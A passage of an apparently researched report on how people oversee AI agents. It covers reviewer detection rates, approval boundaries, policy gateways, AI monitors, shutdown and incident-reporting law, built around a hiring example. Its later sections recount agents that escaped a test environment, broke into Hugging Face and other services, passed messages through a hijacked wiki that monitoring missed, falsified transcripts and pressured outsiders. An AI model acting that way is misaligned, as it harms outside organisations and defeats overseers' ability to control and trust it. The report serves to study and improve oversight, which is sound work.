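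Even at detection rates of 39% or 60%, reviewers stopped some defective code and overreach that would otherwise have gone ahead. People can also improve. In the coding experiment, participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the second round. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people checked no more often than before but chose more relevant checks and interpreted them better. Practice may explain part of the gain, and participants' confidence did not become more accurate.

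A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is a hint at most. If it holds up, people reviewing a reliable agent may be less alert when an error appears, because they may have seen hundreds of correct actions in a row.

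The most favourable detection results come from *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of manipulative website designs such as pre-ticked boxes and confusing questions. Each of 22 participants completed eight tasks alone and watched recordings, which they could stop, of OpenAI's agent Operator doing eight others. Avoidance of pre-ticked boxes rose from 33% when participants worked alone to 80% when they supervised the agent, and avoidance of trick questions rose from 45% to 82%. The paper's text reports an improvement in 14 of 16 tasks, but its table shows 10 improvements, 4 ties and 2 declines.

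This comparison is with people working alone, so it doesn't show how much supervision added to what the agent could do by itself. In an earlier test without supervision, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 designs and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. Supervised runs avoided the first 11 at rates of at least 91%, but rates for the five that needed a person's decision ranged from 25% to 82%. Participants also reported noticing manipulation slightly less often when they supervised, and several said they had looked only at the item the agent picked.

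The timing of a check can matter too. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports an experiment with 48 participants in which confirming an agent's work at intermediate points cut task completion time by 13.54%, and 81% of participants preferred it. This result is about speed, not the share of errors caught, but it suggests that a few well-placed checks need not slow the work down. In hiring, a recruiter could check the match when the record arrives, before the agent ranks the candidate and writes to her. Chen (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, similarly concludes that good oversight depends on drawing attention to critical moments in time, and that more human involvement alone is not enough.

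| Experiment | People and task | Errors caught | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people, coding agent | 39% of hidden defects | 28% before feedback, 51% after |
| Yan | 113 people, simulated assistant | 59.6% of overreach with approval of every action | 20.1 points lower with rules set in advance |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 12 people, web agent's finished answers | 54% of wrong answers | Accuracy g = 0.18 with the new interface |
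| *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* | 22 people, web agent | 25% to 100% avoidance, depending on the design | Better than working alone in 10 of 16 tasks |
| *When Should Users Check?* | 48 people, tasks with several steps | Not the main measure | 13.54% less time with intermediate checks |

### When the reviewer sees another company's summary

None of these experiments involved a person at one company reviewing output that had come through another company's system. The participants could inspect the code, open the website, watch the agent or read an accurate description of each action. The recruiter can do none of this for the background search. She sees only the hiring agent's account of what the service reported, so she would probably catch fewer errors than the participants did.

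The study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues comes closest to the recruiter's situation. One participant, who used the agent to order food, believed a log entry that three items had been added to the cart, when the cart held only two. The researchers' later interfaces also marked a requirement as met whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if the record was false. Unlike that participant, who could have checked the cart, the recruiter cannot look in the service's files.

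The effect of a lossy summary is easy to estimate with the earlier example. Let H be the share of harmful actions a reviewer catches when the warning sign is visible, F the share of harmless ones she wrongly flags, and s the share of harmful cases in which the summary still contains the sign. When the sign is missing, a harmful action looks harmless to her, so she flags it only at the rate F. The share she catches is then

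sH + (1 − s)F

With H = 0.70, F = 0.05 and s = 0.5, the result is 0.375, so she catches about 4 harmful actions in 10 instead of 7. Even if she never missed a visible sign, she would catch only 53%. In the candidate's case, a summary that read "fraud conviction found" and left out "name only" would have removed the one relevant sign.

Timing makes errors even harder to catch. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person provides no meaningful control if she receives the wrong evidence or arrives after the action has taken effect. In a chain of tools and agents, the service may have passed on the record, and the agent may have acted on it, before the recruiter sees anything.

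Adding a second reviewer at the background-check service may not solve the problem, because a plausible match could fool both her and the recruiter for the same reason. The recruiter would also be reading a summary of something the other reviewer had already approved, and each might check less carefully because she knows that someone else is checking. If each caught 70% of harmful matches and their mistakes were independent, together they would miss only 9%, but these effects could make their mistakes overlap.

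## How can a few people oversee many actions?

People who supervise agents miss many errors even when they check every action, and few employers have enough recruiters to check everything. An employer therefore has to decide which actions recruiters should review. The automation boundary separates the actions an agent may take alone from those that need a person's approval. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, treats autonomy as a setting that developers can adjust for each task and tool. For example, the hiring agent could book interviews on its own but need a recruiter's approval to reject a candidate.

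### Setting the boundary action by action

Published lists of risk factors overlap a good deal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that human intervention depend on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a benchmark for deciding when an agent should ask a person, also includes costly or destructive actions and actions based on weak or conflicting evidence. For the hiring agent, most of these factors fall under reversibility, reach, effect on people's rights, and uncertainty about the facts.

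| Action | Can the employer undo it? | Whom does it reach? | Effect on rights | Uncertainty | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search applications | Yes, it changes nothing | The employer only | Small | Low | Agent alone |
| Schedule an interview | Usually, with another message | The candidate | Small | Low | Agent alone, within times that recruiters have set |
| Request a background check | No, the service has the data | The service, the candidate and anyone with her name | Privacy | High if the service matches on names | Agent alone, for shortlisted candidates and approved services |
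| Reject a candidate | Only until someone else has the job | The candidate | Large | Depends on the reason | Recruiter's approval if an adverse record played a part |

Actions of the same type can need different amounts of oversight. Nannini and colleagues give the example of credit scores, which need closer oversight when they are near the threshold for refusal. Similarly, rejecting a job applicant for lacking a compulsory licence is safer than rejecting one based on a name-only match. An EU employer that lets the agent send ordinary rejections unread still needs one of the legal grounds in Article 22 of the GDPR.

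*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing that already requires approval for only some agent actions. Agents can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but they need approval to submit a workflow or write elsewhere in the user's home directory. The limit on writing also keeps agents from freely editing their own settings, which might let them change their permissions. The platform has a mode in which agents act without confirmation, but its developers have not moved any class of action to it.

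The Singapore Consensus would let organisations relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. An employer would need good evidence of that reliability, and a lack of complaints would not be enough, because rejected candidates seldom learn why they were rejected.

### Enforcing limits outside the model

Enforcing a limit outside the model, as with the permissions in an access token, is a more reliable way for the vendor to keep its agent from rejecting anyone on an unconfirmed record than instructing the agent not to. Nannini and colleagues also note that trained models have sometimes acted against human oversight.

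A token's permissions can rule out whole types of action, such as sending emails. A gateway, which is software that every tool call must pass through, can allow, hold or refuse individual calls based on their content. If the hiring agent can reach the email service only through the gateway, it cannot send a rejection that the gateway is holding.

Developers can also look for missing approvals before release. *Agentproof* (2026) represents a workflow as a graph of steps, removes every human step, and checks whether the agent can still reach a sensitive tool. If the agent can still reach "send rejection" with "recruiter approves" removed, at least one route bypasses the recruiter. This works when developers have fixed the possible routes in advance. An agent that chooses its own next step may take a route that isn't in the graph, so the gateway also has to check actions while the agent works.

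### Rules that depend on earlier steps

Ordinary permissions have a further weakness, which is that they usually ignore what the agent has already done. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose "policies on paths" to deal with this. A path is the sequence of steps an agent has taken so far, with the input and output of each. Before the next step, the organisation's software evaluates a function for each policy j:

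πⱼ(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

Here A is the agent, P is the path so far, and s* is the proposed next step. Σ is information shared across the organisation's agents, such as a note from another agent that a candidate has disputed a record. The result is the probability that the step would violate the policy. The same inputs must always give the same result, so an auditor can reproduce the decision later.

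In the hiring example, the employer could set π to 1 if s* is a rejection, P contains an adverse record, and no later step in P confirms whose record it is. Otherwise, π is 0.

| Path so far | Proposed step | π | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read application | Request background record | 0 | Allowed |
| Read application, find that a compulsory licence is missing | Send rejection | 0 | Allowed |
| Read application, receive a fraud record matched on name only | Send rejection | 1 | Held for a recruiter |
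| The same, then a recruiter confirms whose record it is | Send rejection | 0 | Allowed |

The agent may request records and send rejections, but it may not do one after the other without a check in between. Access control based only on the agent and the type of action cannot express this rule, because it can only ban all rejections or allow them all.

When several policies apply, Kaptein and colleagues combine their results into one score:

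v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

The software then lets the step pass, blocks it and ends the task, or "steers" the agent, for example by asking a person to approve. Ten policies that each return 0.1 give a combined score of 0.65, so many small concerns can stop an action that no single policy would stop. The formula gives the true probability of a violation only if the policies' risks are independent. Two policies that react to the same fact would count it twice. Yes-or-no rules, like the one for rejections, largely avoid this problem.

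The organisation must also decide how much risk to accept. Blocking every task would prevent all violations but make the agent useless. Kaptein and colleagues therefore aim for the most useful work within a limit on expected violations. Organisations do not yet have enough records of past violations to set that limit properly.

Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It describes an implementation by Kyvvu, a company that Kaptein and Khan list as an affiliation, but the product's scores indicate how serious a concern is and are not tested probabilities. The framework also covers only one organisation. The vendor's gateway receives the background-check service's record but not the steps that produced it. The safest rule would therefore be to treat a record as unconfirmed whenever the service does not report which details matched.

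### The rule of 2

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, recommends a simpler test in its February 2026 guidance. Under the "rule of 2", an agent should not have all three of these properties without human supervision:

- It processes input that may contain an attack, such as emails from strangers.
- It can access sensitive information.
- It acts automatically, for example by sending messages or changing stored data.

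The AEPD gives the example of an agent that answers emails. A stranger could send it a message with hidden instructions, which might lead the agent to look up private information and send it to the stranger. Nannini and colleagues trace the idea to the programmer Simon Willison, who called a similar combination the "lethal trifecta". Meta then widened the third property in Willison's combination from communicating with outsiders to changing anything.

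The hiring agent has all three properties, because it reads CVs from strangers, handles criminal records and sends emails. It would be useless without access to personal data, and applications will always come from strangers. The vendor can therefore restrict only the agent's automatic actions, so a recruiter would have to supervise what it sends. A strict reading of the rule would also cover interview scheduling, since even a name and an email address are personal data. A recruiter could perhaps supervise the day's schedule as a whole, because the rule does not require a person to approve each action separately.

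The rule would have helped the rejected candidate only indirectly, because it guards against attacks and the background-check service made an honest mistake. The agent could satisfy the rule by accepting input only from trusted sources and still act on the service's false record. The AEPD itself describes the rule as a minimum for cybersecurity and adds that an agent's input must also be complete, consistent and up to date when it affects a decision about a person. The rule is a sensible first check, but the AEPD does not test how many incidents it prevents.

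### Holding one action while other work continues

An approval can take hours, and an employer will be tempted to require fewer of them if each one stops the whole agent. Nannini and colleagues propose holding only the action that needs approval and any later actions that depend on its result. The agent continues with everything else. For the candidate's rejection, this could work as follows:

1. The gateway finds that the rejection relies on an unconfirmed adverse record. It saves the email and the evidence, and tells the agent that approval is pending.
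2. The agent continues with tasks that do not depend on the rejection.
3. A recruiter reviews the case and approves the email, refuses it or asks for more information.
4. If she approves, the gateway checks the agent's permissions and the latest facts again before it sends exactly the email she saw.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a similar mechanism for business software, in which a saved snapshot keeps the details of an action from changing while it waits. Rechecking also matters, because the candidate may have disputed the record in the meantime. In *Right to History* (2026), an approved action goes through all the permission checks again, and the system treats a missed deadline as a refusal. A missed deadline would therefore stop the candidate's rejection from going out, but it would not move her application forward, so the gateway should also pass overdue cases to another recruiter.

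The recruiter needs more than the draft email. In *SemaClaw* (2026), a design for personal agents, an approval request contains the tool's name, the proposed input and the agent's reason. Here that might amount to "send email", the text of the rejection and "fraud conviction", which would hide the mistake. Before releasing the email, the recruiter should see:

- the original record next to the candidate's details, with missing or conflicting details marked
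- how the service matched the record to her
- what the agent would have done without the record
- the candidate's reply, if the employer has asked her about it.

The employer should save this information with the recruiter's decision. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that when approval happens in a separate system, the workflow's log may keep the decision but lose the evidence the reviewer saw. Its design records the decision inside the workflow and enforces it at the irreversible step.

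The harder question is what counts as depending on the rejection.

| Wait for the recruiter | Continue |
|---|---|
| The rejection email | Screening and interviewing other applicants |
| Closing the candidate's application | Keeping her provisional interview time |
| Giving her interview time to someone else | Asking the service for a date of birth |
| Offering this job to another applicant | Work on other vacancies |

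Nannini and colleagues would suspend only actions that directly use the held action's output. Under that rule, a job offer to someone else could go ahead while a candidate's rejection email is on hold, because the offer does not use the email. But the candidate would then lose the job before the recruiter reviewed her case, making the review pointless. The vendor therefore also needs to suspend actions that would defeat the purpose of the hold. Offers could wait for a few days at most, so that one unresolved case does not block the vacancy indefinitely.

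*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) tested parts of this method by replaying 18 shopping, customer support and travel tasks under normal and interrupted conditions, for 540 runs in total. After each run, it checked twice whether a new process could tell what was safe to continue. Later work did not start without a valid result from the step before it in any of the 1,080 checks. When a step failed partway through a task, the software kept the completed work and stopped only the failed step and those that depended on it. *Design and Cross-Domain Evaluation of an Agent Execution Harness* (2026) describes another system that blocks dependent work and lets independent tasks run. These results show that selective stopping is technically feasible for software failures, but not that recruiters make better decisions with it or that it works when dependent steps run at another company.

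The gateway must hold the email until it has been checked. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026), which studies agents that act and reason at the same time, warns that an agent may take a harmful action before a slower monitor can intervene. A monitor that reads rejection emails while the agent is sending them would have this problem.

### Approval in advance

People can also approve a whole class of actions before the agent starts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys existing systems and finds approvals that cover a batch of related actions, a plan or an entire session. Claude Code's "always allow" option, for example, covers a session. Broader approvals save more time, but the person knows less about what she is approving.

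A useful approval for the hiring agent would have clear limits. A recruiter could allow the agent to request up to 50 background checks this week, from one named service and only for shortlisted candidates. The gateway would refuse the fifty-first request and any request to another service. This seems reasonable for background checks because the recruiter can foresee what the agent will do. Approving all candidate rejections in advance would be much riskier, because their effects depend on facts that nobody knows yet.

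*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) raises the broader objection that nobody can list all of an agent's possible actions and failures beforehand, because developers build agents to handle unforeseen situations. People therefore need to assess an agent's actions while it works. This is a strong argument against relying only on rules set in advance, but the employer can reduce the problem by sending any case outside the approved classes to a recruiter.

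Baum and colleagues take this approach in their account of anticipatory oversight. The "normative agenda" that a principal writes before the agent starts has four kinds of content. For the hiring agent, they might be:

- **Purposes:** find qualified people for the post.
- **Authorisation boundaries:** use only the approved background-check service.
- **Considerations:** do not make anyone answer for another person's conduct.
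- **Escalation triggers:** ask a recruiter when a record lacks a date of birth.

The considerations matter when no specific rule covers a case. For example, no trigger on this list would apply if the service returned a record with the right date of birth but the wrong photograph. The agent might still recognise the problem from the stated reason. Baum and colleagues accept that a model may fail to do so, so they also want limits outside the model.

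Some problems become visible only when the principal looks at many results together. The agent that Baum and colleagues imagine working for a research leader also declines meetings. Each refusal makes sense by itself, but over a week most of them go to students who need supervision. Similarly, an employer might find that the service returns far more adverse records for people with common surnames than for others, which would suggest that it is mistaking applicants for other people.

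Baum and colleagues say that organisations should postpone a deployment if they cannot express their reasons in a usable form, inspect the agent's work and make timely corrections. They defend this demanding standard with philosophical arguments but do not test it. Some developers already do parts of what it requires. Those interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* set limits in advance, monitored agents during the work and reviewed the results, though the study cannot show whether these habits prevent errors.

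### Samples, audits and the reviewer's workload

If the hiring agent sends ordinary rejections alone, the employer can still review a random sample. The chance that a sample of n cases includes at least one mistake is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the share of rejections that are wrong. If 1% are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including a mistake, and a sample of 300 has a 95% chance. The reviewer must also recognise it. If she catches only 60% of the mistakes she sees, p falls to an effective 0.6%, and the chances of finding one drop to 45% and 84%.

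Sampling is a reasonable way to find a recurring fault but a poor way to protect any one candidate. An employer that reviews a tenth of its rejections misses about nine in ten wrongly rejected people, even if the reviewer makes no mistakes. It could review a larger share of cases with common surnames or weak evidence, but it should keep part of the sample fully random, because some faults will occur where nobody expects them.

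*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends testing the reviewers too. An employer would insert known errors into the approval queue and count how many its recruiters catch. It could use invented applicants so that missed errors don't harm real people. In a deeper audit, recruiters would reconstruct a finished case and identify where someone could have intervened. The report also suggests leaving some decisions entirely to people, so that they keep the skills they need to judge the agent's work.

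The report also recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer. Suppose a recruiter has two hours a day to review rejections that the agent has held, and each takes six minutes. She can review 20 a day. If the agent holds 30 a day, 50 cases will be waiting after a five-day week, and she will be under pressure to hurry. The employer should then slow the agent down or add another reviewer. To judge when this is needed, it could track how long cases wait, how much time she spends on each and how many deliberately inserted errors she catches. These recommendations draw on research and conversations with industry, but the report does not test them in a trial.

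### Monitors that refer cases to people

Software can read every action, so several research groups are testing AI monitors that select cases for people to review. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) trains a small model to sort each action into one of three groups: execute, ask a person, or refuse. The training labels reflect what actions really did on nine working business services. An organisation can make the monitor more or less cautious by changing one threshold, without retraining it.

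*ReplayRCA* (2026) tests AI supervisors in a simulated office. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor sees the task and the agent's steps so far, then allows the action or replaces it. It can intervene only once per run. The test counts both missed mistakes and interventions that spoil work that would have succeeded. Counting both is sensible because a monitor that stopped every action would catch every error but save nobody any time.

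One objection is that a machine monitor is not human oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that natural persons be able to oversee a high-risk system, and if a monitor approves an agent's rejection, no person has looked at it. The monitor may also make the same mistakes as the agent, a risk that Reid and colleagues warn of when one language model evaluates another. Both could easily accept a plausible false record.

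Supporters can reply that the monitor only selects which cases people review. The Singapore Consensus counts AI-assisted oversight as one form of human oversight, alongside approvals, live monitoring and batch review. People still set the threshold and decide the referred cases, and they can overrule the monitor. This argument is persuasive if people also sample the cases the monitor lets through, since otherwise they would never learn what it misses. It is less persuasive for an individual rejection, because under Article 22 of the GDPR an agent's decision approved by a second program would still be a decision by software alone.

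A monitor also cannot make up for weak human review. If it refers 90% of harmful actions to the recruiter and she catches 60% of those, together they stop 54%. The monitor saves her a lot of reading, but she will catch more errors only if the employer gives her better evidence and lets her spend the saved time studying it.

### Stopping a chain across company borders

When oversight reveals a serious problem, someone must be able to stop the work. Reid and colleagues recommend that an agent that shuts down should also signal its sub-agents to stop. Each sub-agent should have a time limit in case the signal fails, and the platform should cap how many can run at once. According to Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR*, the AEPD's safeguards include hard limits on the number of steps. These limits would also end a task that nobody is watching.

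Reid and colleagues present their shutdown controls for systems that one organisation governs completely. In the hiring example, the employer and the vendor can stop the hiring agent, but a stop signal to another company's sub-agent is only a request unless that company has agreed to obey it. The employer can also revoke the agent's access token, which prevents further access once the revocation reaches the other services but does not undo what has already happened.

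| Situation when the employer stops the agent | Effect of revoking the token | What else the employer must do |
|---|---|---|
| An email is waiting at the gateway | The agent cannot send it | Delete or correct the draft |
| A sub-agent is about to request a record | The service should refuse | Tell the sub-agent's operator to end the task |
| The service has already passed a search to its data supplier | None on the supplier's work | Ask the service to cancel it |
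| The employer has paid for a check | None | Ask for a refund |
| The candidate has received a rejection | None | Send a correction and reopen her application |

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) similarly says that emergency switches and rollbacks may not always work for agents, and that reversing a consequential action may be impossible. A good stopping procedure should therefore include repair. The employer could first freeze everything at the gateway, because a revocation may take time to reach every service. It could then revoke the tokens, ask each company to cancel its tasks and confirm which ones have already finished, and use the logs to find the people it needs to contact.

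The Singapore Consensus says that whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, should oversee the whole chain. For the hiring agent, that is probably the vendor. But the vendor can do this only where other companies cooperate, so its contract with the background-check service should require the service to accept cancellation requests, pass them to its own suppliers and report which searches it could not stop. None of the work described here tests such a shutdown across independent companies.

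No such contract covers the candidate's assistant. If it has already read the rejection and accepted an interview elsewhere for the same time, the employer can send a correction, but only the candidate can decide whether to change her plans again.

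## Who must be told when an agent causes harm in another organisation's systems?

An employer that stops its hiring agent also has to find out what the agent has done elsewhere. Suppose the agent could not confirm a candidate's date of birth, entered a part of the background-check service's database that it had no permission to use, and read other people's records. The employer and the agent's vendor could stop the agent, but the service could protect the people in its files only if it knew what had happened. Several EU and Californian laws require companies to report incidents, mostly to an authority, but none clearly requires the company behind an agent to tell an outside organisation that the agent has entered its systems.

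### What each duty requires

| Rule | Trigger | Who must tell whom | Deadline | Does the injured organisation get its own notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(5) | A deployer identifies a serious incident with a high-risk system | The deployer tells the provider first, then any importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority | Immediately | No |
| AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with a high-risk system | The provider tells the market surveillance authority | 15 days at most; 10 after a death, 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | No |
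| AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | The model provider tells the AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | No |
| GDPR, Article 33 | A breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | The controller tells the data protection authority; a processor tells its controller | 72 hours where feasible; without undue delay for a processor | Only if its own processor suffered the breach |
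| GDPR, Article 34 | A breach likely to cause a high risk to people | The controller tells those people | Without undue delay | No |
| NIS2 | A significant incident at an organisation the law covers | That organisation tells a national cybersecurity body and, where appropriate, its customers | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report within a month | Only if it is such a customer |
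| Cyber Resilience Act | An actively exploited vulnerability in a digital product, or a severe incident affecting its security | The manufacturer tells a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and informs affected users | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report later | Only if it uses the product |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" with a frontier model | The developer tells the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | No |

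The AI Act's duties depend on the term "serious incident". Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that this means a malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The candidate's rejection because of another man's record would probably not qualify as a serious incident, because it was a single false match. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the Commission's draft covers only infringements that significantly interfere with fundamental rights on a large scale, such as discriminatory AI in recruitment. If the service kept confusing applicants whose surnames are common in one region, the vendor might have to report it. The Act's definition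 does not mention scale, so a court could read it more widely than the draft does.

Article 26(5) applies to recruitment from 2 December 2027. Article 73's starting date for recruitment is as unclear as Article 86's, because the EU did not expressly postpone the chapter containing Article 73, but the article covers only high-risk systems. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* gives a maximum fine for ignoring the duty to report, which is the same as the maximum under Article 50(1). Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists early warning among the purposes of reporting, but the warning is for authorities.

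Article 55 already applies. OpenAI has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which sets specific deadlines for the duty to report "without undue delay". According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, these are five days for cybersecurity breaches and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. A company may hesitate to report for fear of legal claims, but the Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

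### Why notices miss strangers

The GDPR and NIS2, an EU cybersecurity law for important sectors, require the organisation that suffered the incident to report it. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* points out that this does not change when the attacker is an AI agent. The GDPR's definition of a breach includes accidental events and does not require a human attacker. If the hiring agent read personal data in the service's database, the service would therefore have to report the breach, and its own security would come under scrutiny. The 72-hour reporting period would begin only when the service became aware of the breach, even if the employer had known for weeks.

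The laws that provide for notifying other organisations rely on existing relationships. A processor tells the controller it works for, a company covered by NIS2 may have to tell its customers, and a software manufacturer tells its users. This works well for an ordinary data breach, because the company that holds the data usually knows whose data it has. But an agent can enter the systems of an organisation that has no relationship with the agent's vendor, user or model provider.

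### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring its models' cyber capabilities and had switched off some safeguards for the test. The agents gained administrator access to some of Hugging Face's systems and copied four private code repositories. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, but found no effect on other public models or datasets.

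The timeline below combines Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) with the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Who knew what | Who told whom, or stopped what |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The matter did not lead to a wider response |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders traced an alert to a cyber evaluation | On-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
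| 5 July | Responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 6–7 July | OpenAI knew of a flaw in the service's software | It told the software's developer, JFrog, and resumed cyber evaluations the next day |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI did not know that its agents were inside Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion that week |
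| 16 July | Hugging Face did not know who ran the agents | It told the public and reported the attack to law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI had read Hugging Face's notice | It contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible | It told Hugging Face and stopped the evaluation |
| 21 July | Both companies knew | OpenAI told the public |

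Only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source, and its staff considered doing so two weeks before the breach. Stopping the June run might not have been enough, because OpenAI started new evaluations in July after fixing the flaw it knew about. Warning the leaders responsible for incident response might have made more difference, because they did not realise at the time that the agents were communicating with each other, or how much that mattered. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

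The notice to Hugging Face came too late to prevent anything. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told they had already been revoked. The notice was still useful because Hugging Face, which until then could only block the intruder, learned which company to work with and ask to switch it off, and where to look for stolen data.

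Other organisations depended more on OpenAI to tell them. OpenAI (2026) said in a 28 July update to its first public statement that its models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more during other evaluations. It promised to keep notifying the owners of those services. The people or companies whose accounts the agents had used might hear nothing unless the service passed the message on.

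OpenAI's account is detailed, but outsiders have checked only part of it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with help from Redwood Research. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway.

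The agents had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, though only on a small scale. A company that relies on such transcripts to tell a victim what happened should therefore compare them with records the agents could not edit.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the outside investigation to 7–13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the formal period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's response or its planned remedies. It therefore provides strong evidence of what the agents did, but almost none on whether OpenAI's staff should have warned someone earlier. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their text, although the investigators say nothing important to their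 conclusions was missing except where they noted it.

### A wiki, a health portal and other developers' tests

In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it to pass messages to each other. They wrote about 18,000 posts in two months. Outside researchers found the posts, which OpenAI's monitoring had missed. TNW reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, weeks after its leadership had learned of it. The company then filed an incident report with the European Commission. A Commission spokesperson would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay".

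The delay was also long in a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An AI agent accessed a Medicare portal in June. The access was discovered in August, but the Australian government was not told until September. For at least two months, the government could not check what the agent had done or protect anyone whose information was at risk. Part of the delay came after the discovery, so better detection alone would not have eliminated it.

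Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also entered outside companies' systems during evaluations. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to a July report by Anadolu Agency. The models included Claude Opus 4.7 and an internal model. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged unauthorised access by their systems.

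Irregular, an outside contractor, was also involved in this kind of testing. A contractor that runs a test may see a problem before the developer does, which adds a step to the chain of notices. Under Article 55, the model provider has the duty to report. A developer therefore needs a contract that requires its contractor to report unexpected contact with outside systems immediately, and that specifies whether the developer or the contractor will tell the harmed organisation.

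The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found similar behaviour in tests it reported in August. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. One agent pressured a real open-source maintainer, much as another agent had pressured the Matplotlib volunteer. The 8% figure applies to the institute's test conditions and does not measure how often agents do this in ordinary use. The tests do show that an agent can burden someone outside a test without breaking into anything, and that person may not realise that a test is under way.

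### Would the law have required notice to the victims?

Articles 26(5) and 73 would not have helped Hugging Face. The Act's main high-risk duties did not yet apply, and a cyber evaluation is not one of its listed high-risk uses in any case.

Article 55 is harder to apply. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI says an internal research model, never meant for release, was mainly responsible for the breach. That model seems to fall within the exclusion. OpenAI could answer any wider reading of the Act by arguing that it designed the test to stay in a sealed environment, and that the agents' escape did not make it a real-world test.

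But a version of GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.6. The exclusion is much harder to invoke for a released model, although OpenAI had reduced the model's safeguards for the test. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. An identical attack by unreleased models alone might not have to be reported. That would be a strange gap, since Hugging Face's losses would be the same whether or not the models were for sale.

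It is also unclear whether the harm was a "serious incident", which depends on its effects on property or people's rights. OpenAI did inform the EU's AI Office, but Article 55 does not require the Office to pass a report on to the injured organisation. If OpenAI had done only what the article requires, Hugging Face might not have been told.

The GDPR could have required Hugging Face to notify a data protection authority and to tell business customers for whom it processed personal data. NIS2 could have required further reports if Hugging Face came within its scope. Neither law would have required OpenAI to notify Hugging Face.

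The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, two months after the breach. If they had applied at the time, JFrog might have had to warn the authorities and the users of its software about the flaws. The law defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one that a "malicious actor" has used, and it is unclear whether that includes an agent nobody told to attack. Even if it does, Hugging Face would not have learned from a warning about JFrog's software that OpenAI's agents were in its systems.

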